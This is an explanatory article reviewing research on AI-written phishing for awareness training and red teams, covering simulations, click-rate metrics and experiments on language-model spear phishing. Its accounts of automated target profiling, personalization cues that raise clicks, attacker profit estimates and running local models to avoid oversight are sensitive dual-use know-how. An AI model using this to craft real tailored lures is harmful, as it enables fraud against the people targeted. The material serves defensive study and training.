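# Phishing and social-engineering content from AI models for awareness training and red teams

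## Phishing messages, workplace simulations and three levels of request

Phishing is a form of social engineering, which means deceiving people to get into a system or obtain money or data. The attacker sends a message made to look legitimate that asks the recipient to click, reply, log in or pay. *Phishing Guidance* (2023), a joint guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA, the FBI and a fourth body, lists stealing login details and installing malware (malicious software) as the two main purposes. Some phishers just want the recipient to transfer money.

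Phishing usually arrives by email, but attackers also use text messages (smishing), voice calls (vishing) and workplace chat. According to CISA, internet telephony makes caller ID easy to fake, and a phone's small screen makes a malicious link harder to spot.

In most phishing, the attacker sends the same message to many recipients. In spear phishing, the attacker writes for a particular recipient, using facts about that person. The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) describes an attacker who gathers information about an individual to pass as a trusted source. *Phishing attacks*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), uses the term more broadly to include campaigns against a whole company that draw on information about the company.

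Large language models can write phishing messages for real attacks or for workplace simulations. Security staff ask for these messages to teach employees and test organizations, and criminals ask for the same text. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) illustrates this overlap with a security company that may want phishing emails as training data for the software that protects its customers, and a scammer who could use the same capability to do harm.

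### The message and the rest of the attack

The lure is the message together with its link or request. The pretext is the false story that makes the request seem reasonable. Besides the pretext, *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model-written phishing, distinguishes the action the recipient is meant to take, the cues that push the recipient to comply (such as a short deadline) and the item that makes the action possible, typically a web address.

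Writing all this is the cheap part of many attacks. The attacker still has to get through several more steps:

1. **Sender address and domain.** The attacker needs an address the recipient will accept. That can mean registering a domain (the part after the @ sign) that resembles a trusted one, or forging the real one. Forgery runs into SPF, DKIM and DMARC, three standards by which a receiving mail system checks a message against rules that the domain's owner has published. If the owner's DMARC policy is "reject", receiving servers that honour it refuse forged mail before delivery.
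2. **Delivery.** Filters look at the sender, the domain, the attachment type and any malware they recognize. They send suspicious mail to the spam folder or block it outright.
3. **The landing page or attachment.** A recipient who clicks usually arrives at a web page. In login theft the page imitates a real login screen. One of the official US definitions collected in NIST's *phishing*, a glossary entry from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, turns on this counterfeit: the victim reveals to it what the attacker needs to impersonate the victim at the real service. Browsers and company networks block many such pages once somebody has identified them.
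4. **Use of the stolen login, or the payment.** A password alone may not open the account if the service asks for a second proof of identity. CISA warns that weaker forms of this check, such as codes sent by text message, can themselves fall to phishing. An attacker after money needs an account to receive it and a payment that nobody stops.

Text alone provides the lure and little else on this list. Chen and colleagues limit their survey in the same way, covering pretexts, requested actions, persuasive cues and web addresses (only as text) but not domain registration, delivery or the harvesting of logins. But text makes up more of some attacks than others. A fraudulent request to pay an invoice into a new account needs no landing page or malware, because the recipient carries out the remaining steps with the company's own payment system. In a voice call, the text serves as the script, and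 email filters don't apply.

NCSC describes a financial company with about 4,000 employees that received 1,800 emails carrying malware and claiming to be an urgent invoice. The emails were well written but used no personal information. A filtering service stopped 1,750, and 50 reached inboxes. Recipients clicked on 14 of those. The malware failed 13 times because the device had up-to-date software. It installed itself once, and the company detected and blocked its attempt to contact its operator, then cleaned the machine within a few hours. Better writing might have drawn more than 14 clicks, but the filter would still have stopped the 1,750 emails because it caught them for their malware.

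### A simulation from permission to debriefing

A phishing simulation is a harmless phishing campaign that an organization runs against its own staff for training or measurement. Staff receive a lure they can click, as in a real attack, but nothing is stolen. It differs from an attack because someone entitled to authorize it has done so in advance.

Getting that permission can involve many departments. Brunken, Buckmann and colleagues (2023), in *To Do This Properly, You Need More Resources*, followed a European company with over 30,000 employees, which they call TruckCorp, for five months while it chose a simulation supplier. The company planned to involve 16 departments and teams, including data protection, the works council (elected employee representatives), the legal department, the mail administrators and the service desk. The lawyers had to consider whether simulated emails infringed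 other companies' trademarks. By a conservative estimate, the selection took 1,794.5 working hours, worth about €54,000, not including the price of the product. NCSC advises any organization to consult its HR department first, because punishing staff for clicking on a message their employer sent "starts to resemble entrapment".

Once they have permission, the organizers choose a lure. Santa Clara University's *Phishing Simulation Program* bases its messages on phishing attempts found at the university. It rules out messages more sophisticated than those the campus typically receives, as well as direct impersonation of staff, faculty or offices. The ban on impersonation protects trust but makes the simulations somewhat less realistic, since CISA lists impersonating supervisors, colleagues and IT personnel among attackers' common techniques.

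TruckCorp's filters would have kept the simulated messages out of mailboxes, so the sender domains had to change. When an organization makes sure its own test mail gets through, the exercise measures how people respond to messages that arrive, but it does not measure how many real phishing messages would arrive. The service desk also needs advance warning. TruckCorp had abandoned an earlier simulation during testing because employees' reports and questions overwhelmed the service desk. For the new trial, in parts of the IT department, the project team drafted an announcement to the participants.

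At Santa Clara, a recipient who clicks on a simulated phishing message lands on a page of tips for recognizing malicious email, and a recipient who is suspicious can press a reporting button in the mail program. The tips page immediately debriefs those who clicked. A fuller debriefing tells all recipients what the message was, which signs gave it away and how to report the next one, and gives management the overall figures. TruckCorp's security division also wanted to know which employees had clicked so that it could direct training to them, but this conflicted with European data-protection law. Santa Clara promises not to report or punish people who click, and rewards those who consistently report suspicious messages. Whether any of these practices make staff safer is disputed.

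A red team is a group of specialists whom an organization hires or employs to attack it and find weaknesses. Awareness training aims to teach the recipient and normally ends at the click, but a red team uses the message as one possible way into the organization. If the message works, the team may go on, within limits agreed beforehand, to test what a stolen login gives access to and whether the defenders notice. It may write to a handful of people instead of the whole staff, and few insiders may know about the test. So a red team can have a legitimate use for a message to one identified employee, which ordinary awareness training rarely needs.

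### What a click rate measures

Simulations usually measure a click rate, the share of recipients who click the link, and a reporting rate, the share who report the message to their security team. In the *NIST Phish Scale User Guide*, Dawkins and Jacobs (2023) calculate both as a share of the people sent the message. Other studies count only delivered messages, which can change the result greatly. In the NCSC case, 14 clicks are 0.8% of the emails sent but 28% of the emails delivered.

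A click also does not always lead to a compromise. In the case above, 14 clicks led to one infection. If the attacker wants a login, the person who clicks must still type a password into the fake page, and that password must be enough to get in. A click rate counts only the people who took the first step the attacker wanted. Investigators need other counts for the later steps, such as how many recipients submitted a password.

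The reporting rate is separate from the click rate, and the two do not add up to 100%, because one person can click and then report, and many do neither. A single quick report can alert the security team to a message in everybody's inbox. The financial company received 25 reports, some from people who had already clicked, and these were its first sign that anything had passed the filter. NCSC also recommends counting reports as well as clicks because an organization that seems to value the absence of problems encourages its staff to keep quiet about them.

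Click rates also depend heavily on the lure. A low click rate can mean that employees are alert, but NIST notes that the message may also have been too easy to spot, irrelevant to the recipients or similar to an earlier exercise. NIST designed the Phish Scale to add a difficulty rating to the click rate. The person running the exercise first counts the message's cues, which are visible features that might give it away or tempt the reader, from a list of 23 kinds. Up to eight cues is "few", nine to 14 is "some", and 15 or more is "many".

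The other half of the rating is premise alignment, meaning how closely the story fits the recipients' work. It has five elements, each scored with an even number from 0 to 8:

premise alignment = E1 + E2 + E3 + E4 − E5

E1 stands for resemblance to a workplace process, E2 for relevance to the recipients' jobs, E3 for fit with current events and E4 for worry about the consequences of not clicking. E5 stands for earlier training or warnings and is subtracted from the total. A final score of 10 or less is weak, 11 to 17 is medium and 18 or more is strong.

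A false late-payment notice sent to a finance department might score 6, 8, 2 and 6 on the first four elements and 4 for training. The training score is subtracted, so the total is 18, a strong alignment. If the message also has few cues, the scale rates it "very difficult" to detect. Heavier training, scored at 8, would lower the total to 14 and the alignment to medium, but the rating would still be "very difficult". Spelling mistakes and impersonal greetings both count as cues, so a language model that writes clean prose and inserts the recipient's name can move a message toward the difficult end of the scale without changing its story.

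### Three levels of request

Requests to an AI model for phishing text differ in how specific the target is, how ready the text is to send and who has given permission. Three levels cover most of the range.

| Level | Target | Readiness | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic example | No real person or organization | A specimen, often with its warning signs marked | None needed while it stays teaching material |
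| Realistic lure for an authorized simulation | An organization or a group of its staff | Complete apart from the tracking link | From the organization, before sending |
| Message tailored to an identified person | One real individual, with facts about that person | Complete and fitted to the recipient | From the organization in a red-team test; from nobody in an attack |

A trainer preparing slides for new employees might ask for a generic example, such as a fake parcel notice from an invented courier. She wants a note beside each suspicious feature and will not send the notice to anyone as real mail.

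At the simulation level, a security officer at an insurance company asks for an email that imitates the company's yearly benefits enrolment message, in the tone its staff are used to, for a campaign that management and HR have approved. The text has to be good enough to send, and anyone who got hold of it could send it to the same staff with a different link.

In the tailored request, the user names a finance manager at a real firm, gives her job title, a project she is working on and the name of a colleague, and asks for a message in that colleague's voice that will get her to open a document. The user could be a thief or a red-team member with a signed agreement.

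The borders between the levels are gradual. Dawkins and Jacobs note that a lure with strong premise alignment comes close to spear phishing, although it may go to a whole department. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, split personal detail into four cumulative steps: workplace, then name and job title, then job responsibilities, then coworkers and shared projects. They showed model-written emails to 180 working adults in the US, who knew the survey was about phishing. The odds that a participant said they intended to click rose by 28% with each step, so they roughly doubled from the first step to the last. The survey did not measure actual clicks. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, studied the same question in an experiment with 7,700 participants.

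Target, readiness and permission can also vary independently. The security company in OpenAI's example wants many complete messages but has no one to send them to. An executive may agree to be tested with a lure tailored to her. Permission is the hardest of the three to judge from a request, because the same words can be used for an approved exercise or a theft. A developer who runs a model as an online service can set rules for such requests and watch for abuse. The developer loses most of that control with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it without supervision.

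Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. An experienced scammer gains little from one generic email that he could have written himself, but may gain a lot from several hundred tailored emails in a language he does not speak.

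## Small experiments with messages tailored to individuals

### First tests in 2023

In *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and public biographical text to generate a personalized email for each of more than 600 British Members of Parliament. Each email cost less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4. Hazell had no formal background in cybersecurity and needed only a few hours for the main steps. The older GPT-3 produced a vague email that could have gone to any member, while GPT-4 included details of one member's career, languages and family background.

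Hazell worries mostly that models will lower the cost of tailoring messages. Researching victims by hand is worthwhile only for the few people whose money or access justifies the effort, so attackers send everyone else a generic message. If a model can do the research and drafting for a few cents, tailoring messages to ordinary targets becomes worthwhile too.

Hazell did not use the emails, as Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. His project therefore has prices but no click rate. He judged the realism of the emails himself and conceded that parts read as exaggerated or contrived.

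For *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding and others sent four kinds of email to 112 participants. Control emails drew clicks from 19–28% of recipients, and emails by GPT-4 from 30–44%. Emails that people wrote by hand using a set of rules called the V-Triad drew clicks from 69–79%, and emails that combined GPT-4 with the same rules from 43–81%.

The V-Triad comes from the security researcher Arun Vishwanath. The three Vs are visibility (how easily the reader takes in the message), vulnerability (the mental shortcuts and circumstances that make someone more likely to comply) and volatility (momentary pressure, such as a deadline, that leaves less time to think). A writer who follows the V-Triad tries to make a message credible and relevant enough that answering it feels routine.

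In 2023, people with good rules clearly beat GPT-4 alone. The result for the combination is harder to interpret. If the 112 participants were split evenly, each group would have 28 people, so each person would count for almost four percentage points. The range of 43–81% also runs from a middling result to the best one in the experiment.

### The 101-person study

Heiding and colleagues ran another comparison in 2024, with newer models and much more personal detail. They released a preprint that December, and the journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), appeared in a volume dated June 2026. Both versions report the same 101 participants, so the click rates describe models from 2024.

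The researchers recruited participants through university mailing lists and flyers on and around university campuses, offering a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work when they signed up. The researchers told them they would receive targeted marketing emails, but not that the emails would imitate phishing or that clicks would be recorded, and fully debriefed them afterward. The university's ethics board had approved the deception because people who expect phishing behave differently.

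Each participant was assigned at random to one of four groups:

- The control group received a real spam message offering a research workshop for a fee. The researchers replaced its link and softened its wording until email programs stopped blocking it.
- The human-expert group received an email that the researchers wrote using the V-Triad and the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of persuasion. It offered a place in a research collaboration, supposedly from a distinguished academic. Everyone in the group received the same text.
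- The automated group received individual emails. A tool built on GPT-4o searched the public web and compiled a profile of each participant, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an email from it.
- The human-assisted group received emails from the same tool, but two of the researchers checked each profile and text and could correct them before sending.

Every link led to a harmless survey. The table gives the number of people who clicked, calculated from the exact percentages in the journal version, and a 95% confidence interval for the click rate, computed from those counts. The interval is roughly the range of true click rates that are plausible given the data.

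| Group | Clicked | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Automated | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| Human-assisted | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

The intervals use Wilson's method, which Heiding and colleagues also used for their error bars. One passage in the article swaps the sizes of the two AI groups, but only the sizes above fit the reported percentages.

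The difference between the automated emails and the control email is large enough to detect even with so few people, with a 95% interval of 17 to 61 percentage points. The claim that automated emails perform "on par" with human experts has weaker support. The two click rates are nearly identical, but the interval for the difference runs from about 26 points in the experts' favour to about 26 in the model's. The researchers had calculated that 100 to 125 participants would be enough to detect a large effect. Detecting a ten-point difference between two groups with the same reliability would have required around 380 people in each. The field experiment by Czybik and colleagues, with 7,700 participants, is large enough to detect such differences.

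The researchers graded the tool's profiles themselves and found that 88% described the correct person with enough information, 8% described the correct person but offered little of use, and 4% described somebody else. The tool already had each participant's affiliation and field from the sign-up form, which makes people with common names much easier to identify. An attacker with only a list of names would probably make more mistakes.

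In their discussion, the researchers mistakenly compare this 88% with 25% from 2023. The 25% is the share of email texts that needed no changes, and the matching figure for 2024 is 71%. That is still a big improvement, but the 2023 grades all come in steps of 25 percentage points, which suggests that the researchers graded very few emails then.

Human assistance added little. The two researchers corrected the profile for 8% of the emails and the text for 48%, and three quarters of their changes to the text were minor wording edits. Checking and correcting took under three minutes per email on average. Doing the whole job by hand for four targets took about 34 minutes per target, most of it spent on research.

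The human-expert result is complicated by a formatting error in 11 of the 24 expert emails, which turned about the last 25 words into one long link. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who received the email as intended. The difference could easily be chance, and the researchers treat it that way. Still, the human benchmark of 54% is based partly on emails with an obvious mistake, and excluding them leaves a sample of only 13 people.

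### What the 12% and the 54% compare

The study's rise from 12% to 54% cannot be attributed to AI, because an email that human experts wrote by hand produced the same rise over the control email.

The control email differed from the automated emails in several ways. Spammers wrote it, it used almost no information about the recipient, and it asked for money, whereas the expert email offered an opportunity. Heiding and colleagues sort phishing into three degrees of personalization: little or none, some (where a person studies or works) and extensive (current projects, interests and collaborators). The control email belongs in the first category, the expert email in the second and the automated emails in the third. Authorship and personal detail changed together, so the click rates don't isolate the effect of either.

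Participants' explanations suggest that the personal detail was a major reason the emails were persuasive. Around 40% of those who answered in the two AI groups said the personal content made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group. Participants found the language and layout of the AI and expert emails equally trustworthy.

A cleaner test would give the same profiles to a model and to skilled human writers, send both sets of emails, and compare the clicks. The difference would show what the model adds as a writer. A separate comparison, with the same writer working with and without the profile, would show what the personal detail adds. In the actual study, one semi-personalized email did as well as 26 individually tailored ones. The click rates fit two explanations. The extra detail may have added little for this audience, since nearly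 everyone at a university can imagine joining a research project, or the human writers may have been better and the extra detail made up for the model's weaker writing.

Recruitment may also have widened the gap. Participants had told the researchers what they worked on and had agreed to receive targeted emails, so a message about their own field fitted what they had been led to expect better than an offer of a paid workshop did.

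Heiding and colleagues also present the result as progress since 2023, when models still needed human help to match experts. But the click rate for the experts' messages was 69–79% in the 2023 experiment and 54% in the later one, so the models caught up partly because the experts did worse. The automated tool's instructions also incorporated the V-Triad, so its closest counterpart in 2023 is GPT-4 combined with the V-Triad, which had a click rate of 43–81%. The tool's 54% is not an improvement on that, but the tool could do more of the work by itself, from finding the information to sending the message.

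The abstract of the journal version gives the total of 101 participants but not the size of each group. The 54% represents 14 clicks on 26 emails, most of them probably opened by students and academics, so it is misleading when quoted without the sample.

### The cost of a tailored email

The journal version also estimates what an attacker could earn per hour of work. In simplified form, the model is:

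profit per hour = (m × p × q − C) / t − w

Here m is the money from one successful attack, p is the probability that the recipient clicks, and q is the probability that a click leads to money. C is the expense per email, t is the hours of human work each email takes, and w is the hourly wage the attacker gives up. Heiding and colleagues set m at $136, an industry estimate, and C at five cents for AI emails (including four cents for running the models) and one cent for the others.

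For a fully automated email, they assume one minute of work. At a middling q of 2.35%, the expected income from one email is $136 × 0.538 × 0.0235, or $1.72. Subtracting the five cents leaves $1.67, or about $100 an hour at 60 emails an hour. An attacker who could otherwise earn the global average wage of $2.25 an hour is about $98 an hour ahead. The table shows the estimates for that wage.

| Share of clicks that pay (q) | Human experts | Automated | Human-assisted |
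|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | −$1.40 | $21.10 | $7.70 |
| 2.35% | $1.20 | $98.00 | $39.70 |
| 7.9% | $9.40 | $341.90 | $141.10 |

Nobody has good data on q. The researchers borrowed their three values from marketing figures for how often a website visit leads to a sale. They acknowledge that they leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which makes phishing look more profitable than it is. At the American wage of $34.55 an hour and the lowest value of q, every method loses money.

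The model also overstates the time the human experts need. It assumes 30 minutes per email, as though they had written a new one for each recipient, but their click rate comes from a single text sent to 24 people. Spread over those 24, the half hour comes to 75 seconds each. In the middle row of the table, that would raise the experts' profit from $1.20 to about $80 an hour, not far below the $98 for automation. The researchers reasonably argue that one email could not serve a large and varied audience, and their claim that AI raises profits by up to 50 times applies to such audiences. For a group as uniform as the one they tested, automation saves much less.

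The researchers also estimate that they spent 260 hours developing the tool, which would cost $16,120 at an engineer's wage. At the global average wage, an attacker would recover that cost after about 2,800 emails with the highest q, 9,900 with the middle value and 45,900 with the lowest, so building a tool makes no financial sense for someone with only a few targets.

Models may also help defenders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged all 51 AI-written emails from the experiment as suspicious, while GPT-4o flagged 15% of them. Claude flagged about 97% of 363 phishing emails of all kinds and none of 18 legitimate emails, but the legitimate sample is so small that the true false-alarm rate could still be 15%. The models could also see the sender's address, which Claude often gave as its reason for suspicion. That clue would be missing if an attacker wrote from a colleague's hijacked account.

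### Four levels of workplace detail

The survey by Francia and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of personal detail, because a single model, GPT-4o, wrote all the emails. Each of the 180 working adults supplied facts about their job and then rated eight emails, two at each of the four levels of detail. They scored how convincing each email was from 0 to 100 and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. Four emails failed to generate, which left 1,436 ratings.

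| Detail in the email | Average convincingness | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Plus name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Plus job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Plus coworker and shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

The odds rose by an average of 28% per level, but the increase was uneven. Adding the name, job title and responsibilities made no statistically clear difference to the intention to click. With the coworker and the project included, the odds were 2.29 times those at the lowest level (95% interval 1.52 to 3.43).

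Among participants who would not open the link, the share who would report the email also fell, from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, while the share who would delete it rose from 14% to 20%. About half would investigate at every level. As a share of all responses, reporting fell from about 25% to 16%. If people behave this way at work, more recipients of a tailored email will intend to click and fewer will warn the security team. However, participants could choose only one answer, so the form did not record whether those who would investigate would also report the email afterwards.

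How the email used the coworker seems to matter. In 300 of the 358 emails at the highest level, a named sender mentioned the coworker, and participants would have opened the link in 47.3% of these. Subtracting them from the total leaves 58 emails whose sender was a department or a named person who did not mention the coworker. Participants would have opened the link in only 12 of those (21%), a lower rate than for emails that mentioned only the workplace. The researchers sorted the emails by sender only after the survey, and the model had chosen the senders, so the difference is tentative and needs a better experiment to test it. It is still some evidence against the idea that each added fact makes an email more persuasive.

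Participants' written comments are consistent with these results. Two thirds of their remarks about personal content described it as convincing and one third as suspicious. The content they found suspicious usually included wrong or vague facts. One message told a participant who did not write lesson plans to bring some, and another referred a participant to an events team that did not exist at their workplace.

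An email with correct facts can also seem suspicious because it came through the wrong channel. Of 62 remarks about the channel, 58 were negative. Participants said that a colleague would have shared the document in Microsoft Teams, or that news of that kind would have come by phone. The request itself often raised suspicion too, and 123 of 161 remarks about it were negative, particularly when the email asked for passwords or account checks. Participants were almost evenly divided on urgency, finding it convincing in 43 remarks and suspicious in 39.

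A model given a person's job title and current project may still lack information about how their office shares documents. A colleague would know, as would an attacker who has been reading the company's mail. Organizations can use this gap by handling all payment changes through one known system, so that an email requesting one is out of place however well it describes the project.

### Saying and clicking

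The 43% in the survey and the 54% in the 101-person study measure different things and cannot be directly compared. Survey participants knew the emails were simulated phishing. They had just answered questions about phishing, none of the links worked, and no genuine emails were mixed in. Even so, nearly 37% of their answers were "open the link". Some participants may have been imagining how they would react on an ordinary day, and others may have meant that the email was well made.

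Stated intentions could be too low, because people who are thinking about phishing are on their guard and may not want to look careless. They could also be too high, because opening a link in a survey has no consequences, and the form had no option to ignore the email, as people do with much of their real mail. Francia and colleagues therefore use the percentages only to compare the four levels, not to estimate real click rates. Since each participant rated emails at every level under the same conditions, the comparison is still valid if all the percentages are too high or too low. It would not be valid if suspicion changed the effect of personal detail, for instance because alert readers check facts that busy readers skim.

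There is some reason to think people notice more flaws in an email when they are asked to rate it than when it simply arrives in their inbox. In the survey, people who had to explain their ratings objected to stock greetings, excessive flattery and tones too formal for their office. In the 101-person study, where the emails arrived among other mail, 11 people received a message in which several lines of text had become one link. Only one mentioned it afterwards, and others in the group wrote that nothing had seemed suspicious.

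A recorded click is only the first step of an attack, and Heiding and colleagues say they still want to measure what happens after it.

### Social-media details judged by strangers

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) studied phishing based on people's private lives rather than their work. They had five models write 17,916 phishing emails that drew on interests, relationships or recent events from the public Instagram posts of 200 people. They didn't send the emails, but compared them with real phishing emails from a database of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that collects reports of phishing.

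Seventy people in the US then rated a small selection on five-point scales. Each read three phishing emails and two harmless ones. Half got phishing emails written by the models, and the other half got real ones. The researchers did not mention that the study concerned AI-written phishing. There were 35 phishing emails of each kind, and three people rated each one.

Readers gave the models' emails an average suspicion score of 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44. The group that saw the models' emails gave the harmless emails 3.11, so they found the models' phishing slightly less suspicious than harmless mail. However, the harmless emails came from the archive of the energy company Enron, and a stranger's old office mail can easily seem odd without its context.

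The real phishing emails were also a weak comparison. They came from a database of emails that people had reported, which probably favours the ones people recognize. When Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had language models score the emails, between 75% and 92% of each model's emails counted as personalized, compared with 8.6% of the real ones. The two groups therefore differed in both authorship and personal detail, as did the emails behind the 12% and 54% figures. The researchers attribute the advantage mainly to the social-media material, because the gap was widest in personalization and sender credibility.

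A comparison among the 35 model-written emails avoids this problem. Readers were less suspicious of emails they found more personalized (a rank correlation of −0.49) and of emails whose sender they found more credible (−0.44). A correlation of −1 would mean that the two rankings ran in exactly opposite order, and 0 that they were unrelated. With only 35 emails, the 95% interval around −0.49 is wide, from roughly −0.2 to −0.7. Seven of the ten most suspicious emails had weak personalization, compared with two of the ten least suspicious. Readers were most suspicious of threats, romantic approaches and offers of a reward for information. They were least suspicious of follow-ups to something the target had recently posted and of messages posing as a known person or organization.

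The same readers scored both personalization and suspicion, so a good general impression of an email could have affected both ratings. The readers were also not the targets, so they couldn't tell whether specific details were correct. They could see that an email mentioned a concert or a birthday, but they couldn't know whether the recipient had been to the concert or when the birthday was.

That is often the deciding point for the target. In the workplace survey, where people read about their own jobs, a third of the remarks on personal content were complaints. The Instagram emails would have given their targets many reasons to complain. A typical one contained between 17 and 50 names of things such as people, places and organizations, but only one or two of its details came from the target's posts, and the model had made up most of the rest.

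## The field experiment with 7,700 university staff

Czybik and colleagues sent phishing emails to their targets' work addresses and counted the clicks, whereas people who didn't know the targets rated the Instagram emails. The experiment covered 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, including researchers, administrators, technicians and student workers. It was part of the university's regular phishing training, and the team presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium, an academic conference, in August 2026.

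### Four kinds of email

The researchers divided the staff among four kinds of email:

- Personalized by a model (3,310 people). Software searched the public web for information linked to the employee's address, condensed it into a profile, picked a suitable sender from a set of invented ones and wrote the email.
- Personalized by hand (100 people). A senior researcher with expertise in phishing spent five minutes researching each person and two minutes writing, using the same information and the same invented senders.
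- Generic, by a model (2,165 people). GPT-4o proposed three texts, and the researchers chose an invitation to a staff survey about internal communication.
- Generic, by hand (2,166 people). The researchers adapted a template from the university's earlier training, a request to change the password for its file-sharing service.

The personalizing software ran small open-weight models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on the researchers' own hardware. The university's privacy rules required this, and an attacker might do the same to avoid an online service whose operator could notice. Most of the emails were conference invitations, offers of collaboration, seminar announcements or administrative notices. The researchers read every email before sending and removed four with inappropriate content.

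Employees could get a personalized email only if the researchers found public information about them online, which they did for 4,010 employees but not for the other 3,731. They split the 3,731 at random between the two generic texts. From the 4,010, they drew 100 at random to receive handwritten emails and sorted the remaining 3,910 into three groups of about equal size, based on the length of the profile the software had written. In each group, 200 people chosen at random (600 in total) received a generic email, and the rest received one personalized by the model.

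### Permission, warning and delivery

The data-protection officers of the university and of the researchers' institution approved the study, and the university's administration and security officer reviewed its design. The personnel council, an elected body that represents employees, had agreed to mandatory phishing training. In return, it required click data to be anonymous so that no employee could face consequences for a click.

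The administration and the council also insisted on warning staff in advance. A week before the first phishing email, all staff received an announcement of the training with links to learning materials but no exact dates. It told them to delete suspicious emails and not to click on links even if they thought the email was part of the exercise. The phishing emails went out during working hours over the next two weeks. Anyone who clicked saw a page explaining the exercise, and a debriefing followed a week after the last email.

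A warning of this kind probably lowers the click rate. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which people who received no warning clicked more often. But all four groups received the warning, so it affects their click rates more than the comparison between them.

The university's spam filter let the researchers' server through, but only 89.5% of the emails arrived, partly because some of the addresses collected from the web were no longer in use. Among the 3,731 people without public information, 88% of the password emails arrived but only 79% of the survey invitations did. The researchers had split these people at random, so dead addresses can't explain the gap, and something else must have stopped some of the invitations.

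### The click rates

The table counts clicks as a share of delivered emails, with 95% intervals computed by Wilson's method, as for the 101-person study.

| Email | Clicked | Delivered | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized by a model | 330 | 3,177 | 10.4% | 9.4–11.5% |
| Personalized by hand | 24 | 99 | 24.2% | 17–34% |
| Generic, by a model | 65 | 1,735 | 3.7% | 3.0–4.7% |
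| Generic, by hand | 79 | 1,918 | 4.1% | 3.3–5.1% |

Czybik and colleagues report a rate of 10.0% for the emails that the model personalized. They say they base their rates on delivered emails, and they do for the other three headline rates, but 10.0% is 330 divided by the 3,310 emails sent. This error slightly understates the model's rate.

The gap between the model and the human author is much larger. The human's click rate was 14 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of 6 to 23 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance even with only 99 emails. This is close to the test missing from the 101-person study, because the model and the human both tailored every email using the same kind of information.

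However, the interval only accounts for chance in who clicked, not for the choice of author. Another researcher might have written emails with click rates of 15% or 35%. The local models were also weak. In a small trial with consenting volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles than they did. The experiment therefore shows that one specialist beat a set of small models, but not how the same specialist would compare with a large commercial one.

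### How much personalization added

Czybik and colleagues say personalization by a model "almost triples" the click rate of generic phishing. Their exact factor is 2.74, which matches the click rate for all personalized emails, including 99 handwritten ones, divided by the rate for all generic emails. Excluding the handwritten emails lowers the factor to 2.6. *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, gives a factor of 2.4 in the text and "three times" in the subtitle.

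All of these factors come from comparing different kinds of people. Everyone who received a personalized email had public information on the web, while 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people who had none. The click rate for generic emails was 3.6% among staff without public information and 5.9% among staff with it. One possible reason is that a larger share of the staff without public information rarely read their university email, and an unread email counts as delivered but never gets a click.

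The 600 people whom the researchers set aside allow a fairer comparison. Among staff with public information, generic emails drew 32 clicks from 547 delivered, or 5.9%, against 10.4% for emails personalized by the model. Personalization therefore multiplied the click rate by about 1.8 (95% interval roughly 1.2 to 2.5), which is closer to "almost doubles" than to "almost triples".

The choice of generic text also affects the factor. Among people with public information, the survey invitation drew clicks from 18 of 264 (6.8%) and the password email from 14 of 283 (4.9%). The model's lead over the survey invitation is so small that the interval just includes zero. Each generic condition used a single text, so a different story could easily have raised or lowered the baseline. The password email was probably easy to beat because the staff had seen similar emails in earlier training. Two such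 emails in 2024 drew clicks from 5.3% of academic staff and 7.0% of other staff.

The experiment also doesn't fully separate the effect of personal detail from that of other differences between the emails. A conference invitation from an outside organization differs from a password warning in topic, sender and tone, even without mentioning the recipient's field. In addition, GPT-4o did not write the personalized emails, so the two model conditions used different models.

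### Longer profiles, fewer clicks

Personalized emails worked worst on the people the software had written the most about. The next table compares them with the generic emails sent to people in the same groups, with results for the two generic texts combined.

| Length of the profile | Personalized by a model | Generic |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) |
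| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |

Personalization roughly doubled the click rate for people with short and medium profiles. It made hardly any difference for people with long profiles, but the generic group is small, so the true effect could be as much as four percentage points in either direction.

Czybik and colleagues think the models handled long material badly. Given little material, a model reused the few facts it had and wrote a short email that stayed close to them. Given more, it paraphrased, dropped details and drifted off the subject. The researchers cite word overlap as evidence. Profiles in the short group shared more vocabulary with their source web text than profiles in the long group did. In the long group, 70% of emails shared almost none of their most frequent words with the profile's most frequent words, compared with 65% in the short group and 62% in the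 medium group.

The first of these measurements shows a clear difference, but it concerns the step from web text to profile. The emails themselves differed only slightly. Typically, 17% of a profile's words reappeared in the email in the long group and 18% in the other two, a difference that seems too small to explain a halved click rate. Counting shared words also misses errors. The researchers noticed that the models sometimes blended people with similar names, and a long profile has more room for details about the wrong person. Participants in the survey by Francia and colleagues often found wrong or vague details suspicious, so a few mistakes could have reduced clicks more than the paraphrasing did.

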